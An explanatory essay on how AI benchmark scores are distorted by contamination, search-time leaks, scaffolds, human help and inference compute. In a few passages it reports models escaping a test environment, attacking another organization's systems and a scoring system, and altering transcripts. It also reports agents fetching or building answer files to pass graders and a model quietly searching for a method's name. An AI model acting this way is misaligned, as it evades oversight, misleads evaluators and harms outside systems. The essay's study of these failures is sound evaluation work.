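*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports tests of contamination detection methods on a small Llama model that the researchers had deliberately contaminated. They measured how often each method rated a contaminated question as more suspicious than a clean one, where guessing would score 50 percent. Across six benchmarks, a completion probe averaged about 53 percent, and a method that looks for unusual similarity among a model's repeated answers averaged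 about 56 percent.

The researchers then gave the model 156 steps of reinforcement learning, after which the two averages were about 55 and 53 percent. They concluded that more of this training makes contamination harder to detect, but these two methods had hardly worked even before it.

Evaluators can also compare a model's accuracy on items published before and after its training data cutoff. A sharp drop on the newer items suggests that the model remembered the older ones, though the newer items may just be harder. The comparison depends on the developer stating the cutoff date correctly.

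Writing a new test to match the old one reduces differences in difficulty between them. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, the set of mathematical word problems. Their paper, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written by people without help from language models. The researchers matched the two sets on the number of steps in each solution, the size of the answers and how often people solved the problems.

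Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the most capable models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorization. That relationship explained only about a third of the variation in the drops, so memorized text was probably not the only cause.

A parallel test cannot reliably detect small leaks. For a model that gets 80 percent right, the standard error of the difference between two sets of about 1,200 problems each is roughly 1.6 points. An 8-point drop is much larger than that, but a 1-point drop could easily be chance. A parallel test also cannot reveal practice on similar problems, because that practice raises both scores.

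GSM1k is now mostly of historical interest because current models solve nearly all such problems. More recent work suggests that even a carefully matched test can miss contamination. Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched an open training dataset for items with the same content as test items but different wording. They found such duplicates for 76 percent of the problems in CodeForces, a programming test, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

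In controlled experiments, training on duplicates of benchmark questions raised accuracy by up to 22 points, and by 10 to 11 points when the duplicates were about as common as in real training data. Accuracy also rose on questions from the same benchmark that the researchers had held out of the training, but mostly not on other benchmarks of similar skills. The model would probably show much of the same gain on new questions that closely imitate the benchmark, so its scores on the old and new questions could be close even though it had learned little of general use.

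### Answers found by web search

A model that searches the web during a test can find answers that were never in its training data. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) named this problem. For about 3 percent of the questions on three benchmarks, search agents found copies of the test with the answers on Hugging Face. Their accuracy on those questions fell after the researchers blocked the site.

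In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six medical benchmarks. Their main experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches they could inspect step by step. They distinguished between a search result that pointed to a benchmark, a page that contained the question without the answer, and a page that contained both. Only pages with both the question and the answer consistently improved the agent's accuracy.

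On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found pages with the answers to about 24 percent of the questions. Its provisional answer was right 19 percent of the time just before it found a leaked answer, and 79 percent of the time one turn later. The 19 percent is artificially low because Wang and colleagues counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet proposed an answer.

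One study estimated that search-time contamination could raise scores by up to 4 percent, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The estimate appears to come from comparing the agent's score on all 149 questions, 24.8 percent, with its score on the 77 whose search results did not point to a benchmark, 20.8 percent. But the agent found leaked answers to only three questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The rest of the difference may be because the 77 questions were harder.

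Leaks add little to the score of a model that already knows the answers. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. That makes c 0.6 in the formula, but the model scored 99 percent with search and 97 percent without, so leaks raised its score by at most about 2 points.

Restricting an agent to reputable sources may not prevent leaks either. Valyu, another commercial agent, had no leaks on the same 100 questions, probably because it relied on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. But when Wang and colleagues tested it on questions made from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78 percent.

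Anthropic corrected its published scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after finding leaks in BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. In the multi-agent version, Anthropic flagged 11 answers that the agents had reached in unintended ways. It blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions. The agents still got eight right, so the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the score would have fallen by almost 0.9 points instead of 0.24. In the single-agent version, it marked three newly flagged answers wrong without rerunning the questions, which assumes that a₀ was zero.

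Evaluators can't switch off the web when they are testing search, so *BrowseComp-Plus* replaces it with a fixed set of documents that people have checked. This also lets researchers measure the effects of the model and the search engine separately. GPT-5 answered 55.9 percent of the questions with a basic keyword search engine and 70.1 percent with a better one. But a fixed collection can't show how well an agent handles the open web.

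Models can escape a closed test environment. Angulo and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped theirs and broke into another organization's systems. OpenAI, which had relaxed its usual safety settings for the test, first reported that the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation found that they had been attacking the scoring system. Reviewing transcripts, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does, can reveal when a model simply looks up answers, but these models had altered the transcripts.

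### When the answer becomes public knowledge

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results of a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents try to invent a training method as good as one from a recent scientific paper. The method to match, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access. After Epoch adjusted for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15 percent of SDPO's improvement. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

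Before Epoch finished its report, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO. Astra did not mention SDPO in its submission, but it had searched for the method's name in the code Epoch supplied. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

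The answer to Epoch's test was in a published paper, not a leaked copy of the test, and a company that wants help with AI research would want its model trained on that paper. But the paper changed what the test measured, because Sol and Fable 5 had to invent a method, while the newer models could recall one and try to make it work. Epoch can't restore the original test by hiding the task or cutting off the internet. It needs another invention too recent to be in the models' training data, and it will need a new one each time developers update that data.

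The newer models' results are still useful as an upper limit. Astra probably knew the method and still didn't match the paper's result, so it would probably not have done better without that knowledge. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's text. These failures suggest that carrying out a research idea is difficult for the models even when they don't have to come up with it.

### Private, rotating and post-cutoff tests

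A private test is a good defence against direct copying, as long as the questions stay private. An evaluator who runs it on a commercial model usually has to send the questions to the developer's computers, and must trust the developer not to train on them. OpenAI favours privately written tests and cites its own GDPval, for which professionals write tasks in their fields and trained reviewers grade the answers. OpenAI acknowledges that this approach takes a lot of resources.

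Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The LessWrong audit was possible because anyone could read SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, and outsiders found the leak in Soofi S because its training data was open. The Soofi developers later cited a test that confirmed their results, but Ellamind, a member of their own consortium, had run it with withheld questions that outsiders could not inspect.

An evaluator can let others check some of the test by publishing a random sample of its tasks and removing them from the test. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a sample of 100 will usually contain 21 to 39 broken ones. A sample of that size would have been enough to warn people about the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro without revealing the other 631.

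A rotating test replaces its questions regularly, so the evaluator can publish each old set in full. The new questions must be as hard as the old ones, or a change in the score may come from the questions instead of the model. To compare an old model with a new one, the evaluator has to run both on the same set, which is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the old model. Each new set also needs careful checking. For SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each task and still missed faults in at least 82 of the 500 they kept.

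A model can't have memorized the answers to questions about events after its training cutoff, and the evaluator can publish such questions immediately. But the model may still find the answers online, and the questions work only for models whose cutoff is before the events. GPT-5.6 Sol's cutoff was early enough for Epoch's task, but GPT-6 Astra's probably wasn't, so a fair comparison of the two models' ability to invent methods would need a task that was new to both.

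## Scaffolds and human help

Even on a task that is new to every model, two evaluators can get very different scores from the same model if they use different scaffolds. A language model only turns text into more text, so the scaffold supplies its input and acts on its output. Because people usually design the scaffold, part of the score reflects their work.

### One task, step by step

Suppose an online shop charges sales tax twice on discounted goods, and an evaluator asks an agent to fix the fault. A typical scaffold works like this:

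1. It sends the model a prompt containing the complaint, a list of the program's files and some general advice, such as to reproduce a fault before changing any code.
2. It connects the model to tools. When the model writes a request to search the files for "tax", the scaffold runs the search and returns the results.
3. It manages the model's memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the scaffold has to drop or summarize earlier steps.
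4. It runs the shop's tests after each change and shows the model any errors.
5. If the tests fail, it lets the model try again, perhaps starting from the original code.
6. If several attempts pass, it picks one to submit, for instance by asking a second model to compare them.

Suppose the model's first repair removes the tax altogether, a test detects the error, and the second repair works. The model wrote both repairs, but without the test it would have submitted the wrong one. The passing result depends on both the model and the scaffold, so a researcher comparing models also needs to know how much the result would change with a different scaffold.

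### ARC-AGI-3 with two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's puzzle benchmark, consists of small turn-based games. The agent sees a grid of colored cells and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs on each level compared with the median for people who completed that level.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two scaffolds that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, now uses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the developer built for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which replaces a long history with a shorter version.

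Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the December scores for two models with both:

| | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter added 29.7 points to Astra's score and 47.7 to Argon's, so evaluators can't correct for the scaffold by subtracting a fixed number of points. Astra's lead over Argon shrank from 20.5 points to 2.5, partly because no score can exceed 100 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest Standard score, 81.2 percent.

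ARC Prize tested an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort. Its Standard scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, and its adapter scores ranged from 96.7 to 99.9 percent. At the highest effort, the adapter raised the score from 62.7 to 98.6 percent and cut the cost from $26,098 to $17,332. The adapter results suggest that, to play these games well, Astra mostly needs to remember the reasoning it has already done, although the Standard results alone would suggest that it needs to do a lot of reasoning.

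According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages.

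OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction. Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games, up from 13.3 percent, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later showed the same pattern on games that are not public.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and because the foundation believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games through that interface. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its products. The two approaches measure different things, and ARC Prize now publishes scores from both.

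The same interface can still suit some models better than others. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more performance under the Standard harness than one trained to write good notes. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra's notes were unusually precise, with a shorthand for objects, rules and planned moves. A Standard score therefore partly measures note-taking, which may not matter to some readers.

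### Other experiments with a fixed model

Karten's *Continual Harness* compares the scaffold of that name with another, Hermes, on ARC-AGI-3's public games, using the same model and interface. Continual Harness scored 20.54 percent for $774, and Hermes scored 8.25 percent for $5,674. Continual Harness revises its own way of playing during the session, so some of the design work happens during the measured run. The $774 should cover that work, but not the time Karten spent writing the scaffold.

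One scaffold may outperform another only because it is faster. *Benchmarks as Software* tested scaffolds on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. With the same OpenAI model, switching from OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, to Terminus 2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap. The model could solve the tasks with either scaffold, but it often ran out of time with Terminus 2. The gap matters to a customer with a strict deadline, but may not matter to one who can leave the agent running overnight.

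*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports the largest difference between scaffolds. Their scaffold, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games with Schema and 13.33 percent with the official scaffold.

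The 95 percent figure is probably inflated. Anyone can play the public games, so designers can refine a scaffold on the same games that determine its score. Zeng and colleagues also reran every game that scored below 80, using a higher effort setting, and kept the better result. A person with an unfamiliar problem can't use an official score to decide when to try again. But these advantages can hardly explain the whole 82-point difference.

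### Base and peak, closed and open

A benchmark can keep shared settings separate from tuning for each task, as SPEC does with its base and peak scores. Even for a peak score, all the programs must build on one unchanged system. If a compiler patch speeds up one C++ program and slows down another, the vendor can't install it for the first and remove it for the second.

SPEC makes an exception for *portability* settings, which may differ between programs even in a base run. SPEC's committee must approve them, and normally does so only if a program can't build or run correctly otherwise. An AI benchmark needs a similar exception because developers' services accept requests in different formats. Retaining a model's reasoning wouldn't qualify, since Astra can play the games without it.

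A base score could include a developer's own features. SPEC lets vendors choose their compiler but requires each vendor to use the same one for all programs in a given language. The Provider Adapter follows this pattern if a developer uses its own features with the same settings in every game. The Standard harness is stricter and closer to MLPerf's closed division.

Mattson and colleagues explain that every entrant in the closed division, which is meant for direct comparison of systems, trains a model mathematically equivalent to a reference version and may adjust only certain settings. The open division, meant for new ideas, keeps the dataset and the measure of quality but lets entrants change the model and the training method. ARC Prize similarly lists custom scaffolds separately on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, with their authors, scores and costs.

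| What entrants may change | Computer benchmark | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Very little | MLPerf closed | Standard harness |
| Their own software, with the same settings for every task | SPEC base | Provider Adapter harness |
| The settings for each task | SPEC peak | No direct equivalent |
| Most of the method | MLPerf open | Community leaderboard |

MLPerf's reference versions are not optimized, and Mattson and colleagues warn against using them to judge performance. The same caution applies to a minimal scaffold. It can show how models compare under one interface, but a low score doesn't show that a model lacks the ability being tested.

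### Who pays for the design

The work of designing a scaffold is part of *S*, the setup cost in the break-even formula. Customers pay for this work through the price if a developer includes the scaffold with its model, but if a team builds a scaffold for one benchmark, its customers may have to pay for similar work before they get similar results.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how much work a competition entry can involve. Frieder's system used an open 176-billion-parameter model, shrunk to fit the contest's limited hardware. It also used a small helper model to speed up text generation, software to save each session's state, and separate procedures for the two benchmarks. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents independently wrote and tested programs, and another component revised their answers. One chosen entry for each benchmark also used a model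 with further training.

The best ARC-AGI-3 entry scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics processor. The contest limited hardware and running time, but the nine hours exclude the earlier engineering. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices, so crediting either the original model or any one part of the scaffold would be misleading. Faisal reports that all the winning entries are open source. Later users can therefore benefit from the winners' design work without repeating it.

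To limit the advantage of entrants who can afford more tuning, MLPerf lets entrants rerun their systems with another entrant's hyperparameters after all entries are in. They may not make any other changes to hardware or software. This improved several results in the first two rounds. AI benchmarks could let entrants borrow scaffolds in the same way. If a losing model catches up when run with the winner's scaffold, most of the winner's lead came from the scaffold.

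### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain can be easy on one benchmark and very hard on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the increase in training compute that would have raised the score as much as the improvement did.

Let f(C) be the score of a model trained with compute *C*, and g(C) the score of the same model with a scaffold or other enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is the number *k* for which:

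f(kC) = g(C)

To estimate *k*, researchers test models of different sizes without the enhancement and plot a curve of score against training compute. They then test one model with the enhancement and find the point on the curve with the same score.

In the 2021 OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, Karl Cobbe and colleagues had a model with 6 billion parameters write 100 solutions to each problem. A second model, trained to recognize correct solutions, chose the best. This combination did slightly better than a single answer from a model with 175 billion parameters. The larger model had about 30 times as many parameters and was trained on the same amount of text, so it used about 30 times the training compute. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore about 30, without counting the extra computation needed to write 100 solutions.

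Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results for five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing among answers, and generated training data. Most had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Enhancements that required further training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

The value of *k* depends heavily on how steeply scores rise with training compute. Suppose a scaffold adds 10 points. If tenfold more training compute would add 15 points, *k* is 10^(10/15), or about 4.6. If it would add only 5 points, *k* is 10², or 100. A large *k* may therefore mean that the scaffold is very good or that extra training does little for that task. The gains from two enhancements also can't simply be multiplied, because both may correct the same mistakes.

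### Too little elicitation

Careful preparation can produce a higher score than customers will get, but an evaluator can also underestimate a model. Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3's official test games before OpenAI changed the two memory settings. OpenAI says it had already seen this problem with other evaluators whose scaffolds dropped the model's reasoning.

This mistake can be serious when the test is for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50 percent on a hacking test. An evaluator uses a simple scaffold, gets 13 percent, and the developer releases the model without the safeguards. If a criminal group then builds a scaffold that raises the score to 95 percent, the test has failed. The 13 and 95 percent figures are Sol's scores on the public games with the official scaffold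 and with Schema, respectively. Although the games are harmless and the Schema figure is generous, the gap shows how much testing with a simple scaffold can understate a model's abilities.

Tests for dangerous abilities should include whatever preparation a capable user could supply. For hacking, this means standard security tools, working memory, repeated attempts, and a scaffold that competent engineers have spent time improving. If the developer will publish the model's weights, the tests should also include further training, since anyone could then train the model. The evaluator should state what kind of user the test assumes, for instance five engineers with two months and $100,000. But the evaluator shouldn't give the agent the password to the test network, because a real attacker wouldn't have the equivalent.

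If a skilled team solves the hard parts itself, the result measures the team's skill more than the model's. The evaluator can check this by giving a similar team the same tools and time without the model. If the team with the model breaks into eight of ten networks and the team without it breaks into seven, the model has added little, even though an 80 percent success rate looks alarming.

A failed attempt doesn't prove that a model is safe, because users may find better methods after its release. Davidson and colleagues warned that improvements to a leading model are hard to control because many different people could make them. An evaluator who finds a score just below a danger threshold should allow for later improvements instead of passing the model.

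### Scaffolds that contain answers

A scaffold can legitimately include advice such as "Run the tests before you finish", which helps with almost any programming task. But if the scaffold contains the expected answer to one task, it helps only with that task, and the score is no longer evidence that the model could solve it.

In Stein, Brown and colleagues' *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, an AI auditor examined 364 records from the submission that led the Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranking in March 2026. The submission's scaffold gave the model a file of instructions for each task. On two tasks, the file clearly contained the exact answer the grader expected. Stein and colleagues replaced every run whose record mentioned such a file with one from the next-best submission using the same model. The score fell from 81.8 to 71.7 percent, and the submission dropped from 1st to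 14th.

That ten-point drop is an estimate of how much the files might have helped, and some of them may have contained only ordinary advice. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so counting the two clearest cases as failures would lower the score by at most 2.2 points. But those two cases are enough to show that the published score didn't reflect the agent's ability alone.

Stein and colleagues accuse the developer of supplying the answers, but Terminal-Bench's maintainers say that the agent built the file itself at the start of each task and in several cases downloaded a solution from the internet. The maintainers changed the scores for those runs to zero. One file that Stein and colleagues quote describes an earlier failed run and gives the answer the grader was checking for. An internet search doesn't readily explain that, so at least some of the information probably came from earlier test results.

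The maintainers found problems with other submissions too. One company had given its agent the tests for each task, which it said was an accident. Another had hidden encrypted solutions in its agent's software and later apologized. It had also changed the time limits in an earlier submission, and said it hadn't known this was against the rules. Longer limits can matter a lot, since extra time was enough to close the 29.9-point gap between Codex and Terminus 2.

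### Hidden workers and earlier discoveries

People can also supply the answers while a system is running. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. The company had said its AI could complete purchases on any shopping website. According to the indictment, the automation rate was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere placed the orders by hand.

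A demonstration would not have exposed this, because the orders went through either way. The difference would have appeared in the costs, since the company pays to design a scaffold once but pays contractors for every purchase. A business can reasonably sell a service that combines software and people, but investors who think the service is all software will expect costs to fall much faster than they can.

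Human work that came before an AI result is harder to account for. In 2026 OpenAI produced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces inside the atomic nucleus, is mathematically well defined. The proof included a version for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. A committee of five experts reviewed it, and in November Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited", but they did not name that work.

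The missing credit doesn't make the proof wrong. Mathematicians often build on earlier results, and an AI system should be allowed to do the same. But the proof is stronger evidence of what the system could do with that work available than of whether it could have come up with the whole approach alone. Readers need the citations to tell which steps were new.

The committee helped to establish what OpenAI had proved, without supplying the proof. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that it is the theorem people care about. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

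Another of OpenAI's proofs, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, used an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed, according to Scientific American. That proof could encourage a company that has a promising method but no time to work out the details. It is weaker evidence of how the system would do on a problem for which nobody has yet found a promising method.

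## Inference compute and repeated attempts

A model can often score higher when it uses more computation on each question, without any change to the model or its scaffold. It can use the extra computation for one long attempt, which leaves time to plan, check its work and correct mistakes. It can also make several separate attempts, but someone or something must then choose among them.

Voting is a simple way to choose among a model's repeated answers. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly on each attempt, and its errors are independent. The majority of five answers is right 68 percent of the time, and the majority of 25 is right 85 percent of the time. On a harder question, where the chance is 40 percent, the majority of 25 is right 15 percent of the time. Adding votes makes the model's most likely answer more likely to win, whether or not it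 is correct. When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with far fewer than half the votes, because the wrong votes are often split among several answers.

A reliable checker is better than a vote. If a program can test each answer, the system can find one correct answer among 99 wrong ones.

### At least one success in k attempts

Let *p* now stand for the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is called *pass@k*:

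pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so pass@10 (the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds) is about 65 percent. An evaluator could report either 10 or 65 percent for the same model on the same task.

The formula applies to one task at a time. A model that averages 10 percent on a benchmark may have a 10 percent chance on every task, or it may always solve a tenth of the tasks and never the rest. In the second case, pass@10 is still 10 percent. Evaluators therefore have to estimate pass@k for each task and then average the results.

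If an evaluator makes *n* attempts at a task and *s* of them succeed, the usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain a success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − s, k)/C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The evaluation nonprofit METR, for example, has run models about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. If two of eight runs succeed, there are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four runs, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them include no success. The estimate of pass@4 is therefore 55/70, or about 79 percent.

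Pass@k is a fair score when the user can recognize success easily and reliably. An intruder finds out immediately whether a password works, and a mathematician can have Lean check a formal proof. But a patient who receives ten different diagnoses can't tell which one is right, even if one of them probably is. For diagnosis, the evaluator should measure how often the system's final choice is correct.

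Many checkers fall between these cases. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones, and the system submits the first answer that passes. The share of submitted answers that are correct is then:

p/(p + f(1 − p))

Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of being correct, and the checker accepts every correct answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. Then only 69 percent of the submitted answers are correct. With ten attempts per task, the system gets about 55 percent of the tasks right and submits a wrong answer to about a quarter of them. Further attempts can't raise its accuracy above 69 percent, because they also give the checker more wrong answers to accept. On harder tasks, where each attempt has a 1 percent chance of being correct, only 17 percent of the answers submitted using the same checker are correct. The lenient tests in SWE-bench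 Pro also accept some wrong answers.

### Cost per success

A user who can recognize success may keep trying until an attempt works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this takes 1/p attempts on average, so if each attempt costs $2 and succeeds a tenth of the time, a success costs $20 on average. If an engineer also has to spend $15 worth of time reviewing each attempt, the average cost per success rises to $170, because the engineer reviews an average of nine failures as well as the success.

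The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studied these costs with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* defines *cost per success* as the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. The figure depends on when the evaluator stops each run, as an invented example of 100 runs at one task shows:

| Limit per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
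|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 5 | $195 | $39 |
| $10 | 40 | $780 | $19.50 |
| $50 | 45 | $3,055 | $68 |

The total is less than 100 times the limit because successful runs stop early. A $2 limit cuts off many runs that would have succeeded, while with a $50 limit most of the money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. On their own difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular also found that cost per success falls and then rises as the limit increases.

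In this example, a customer with $50 should give up on each run after $10 and start again. Five independent $10 attempts would succeed at least once 92 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for one long run. But some tasks can't be finished in a short run. AISI has a practice network called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into fully. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 3 million tokens each would use the same total and probably all fail.

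### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1

In December 2024 OpenAI showed how much inference compute could go into one benchmark score with o3, a then-unreleased model that reasoned at length before it answered. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives o3's results at two levels of compute on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of Chollet's puzzle benchmark. The table's first two rows are for 100 semi-private tasks, and the others are for 400 public ones.

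| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens | Listed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 |
| Semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 |
| Public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $66,772 |
| Public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $760,000 |

On the semi-private tasks, using about 172 times as much compute raised the score by 11.8 points. At the listed prices, each additional point, equal to one task in a set of 100, cost roughly $38,000. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. A 172-fold increase is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling of compute added an average of 1.6 points. With only two measurements, we can't tell whether most of the gain came from the earlier or later doublings.

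ARC Prize argued that o3's result was more than brute force, because no amount of extra compute would have brought GPT-4 to the same score. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model earlier that year, had scored 5 percent. That is a good reason to credit the model as well as the compute, but OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75 percent of the benchmark's public training set. ARC Prize couldn't test a version without that training, so the result doesn't show how much the training helped.

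ARC Prize has revised the dollar figures twice. In March 2025 it recalculated them using the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, and in December 2025 it used the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. Three of the four totals match the o3-pro price. The fourth, for the six-sample run on the public tasks, is listed as $66,772 but would be $8,880 at that price. The listed total works out at about $600 per million tokens, so it is probably left over from the March revision.

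The run that scored 75.7 percent cost $2,680 at $80 per million tokens, so it easily qualified for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which has a $10,000 limit. At $600 per million tokens, the same amount of work would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit. Because ARC Prize published the token counts, anyone can recalculate the cost when prices change.

If the leftover figure does reflect o1-pro's price, the newer model cost 87 percent less per token, which suggests how quickly inference can become cheaper. Two more cuts of that size would lower the cost of the 1,024-sample setting from $4,560 per task to about $81. A score that is too expensive to matter when an evaluator publishes it may therefore become affordable within a few years, even if nobody improves the model.

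Token counts alone aren't enough to compare models, because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. In September 2025 a million output tokens cost $75 from Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 cents from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Readers need the number of tokens, the price the evaluator assumed and the date of that price.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scored much lower than the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41 percent on the semi-private tasks at low reasoning effort and 53 percent at medium effort. OpenAI said the released version was a different model, that it had not been trained directly on ARC-AGI, and that customers couldn't use as much compute as the preview had used. OpenAI had also tuned the model for chat. The drop from 75.7 to 53 percent reflects all these changes, so it doesn't measure the effect of compute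 alone.

At high effort, the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and failed or timed out on the rest. Of those 37 answers, 82 percent were correct. If the other 63 count as wrong, the score is about 30 percent. ARC Prize kept the high-effort results off its leaderboard because the unanswered tasks tended to be the harder ones. At medium effort, only seven answers were missing, and ARC Prize counted them as wrong.

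### Where more compute helps

Most evaluators limit the tokens, time or steps that an agent can use. Until late 2025, these limits made little difference to many results, because models often got stuck early and gained nothing from a larger budget. In their hacking tests, AISI and Irregular found that the newest models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

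The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Going from 5 million to 10 million tokens added about as much as going from 25 million to 50 million, although the second step used five times as many extra tokens. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 each on average and never more than $60. The main expense comes from repeating such runs across many tasks.

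AISI later found that extra compute also brought gains outside hacking. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. Results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, improved by about 22 percent with budgets of up to 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack. That would explain why it helps less with medical advice, where the agent usually gets no such feedback.

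Asking a model to reason harder can lower its score. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They compared levels of reasoning effort for three of the models, and higher effort reduced accuracy in most cases. These models are now old, and changing the effort setting is different from letting an agent continue past a limit. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the most expensive setting is the best one.

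Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against cost, in both dollars and tokens, and mark the *Pareto frontier*. An agent is on the frontier if every cheaper agent is less accurate and every more accurate agent costs more. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30 percent, while o4-mini scored 27 percent at about a fifth of the cost. GPT-5 ranks first by accuracy, but it cost about 4.5 times as much per success as o4-mini.

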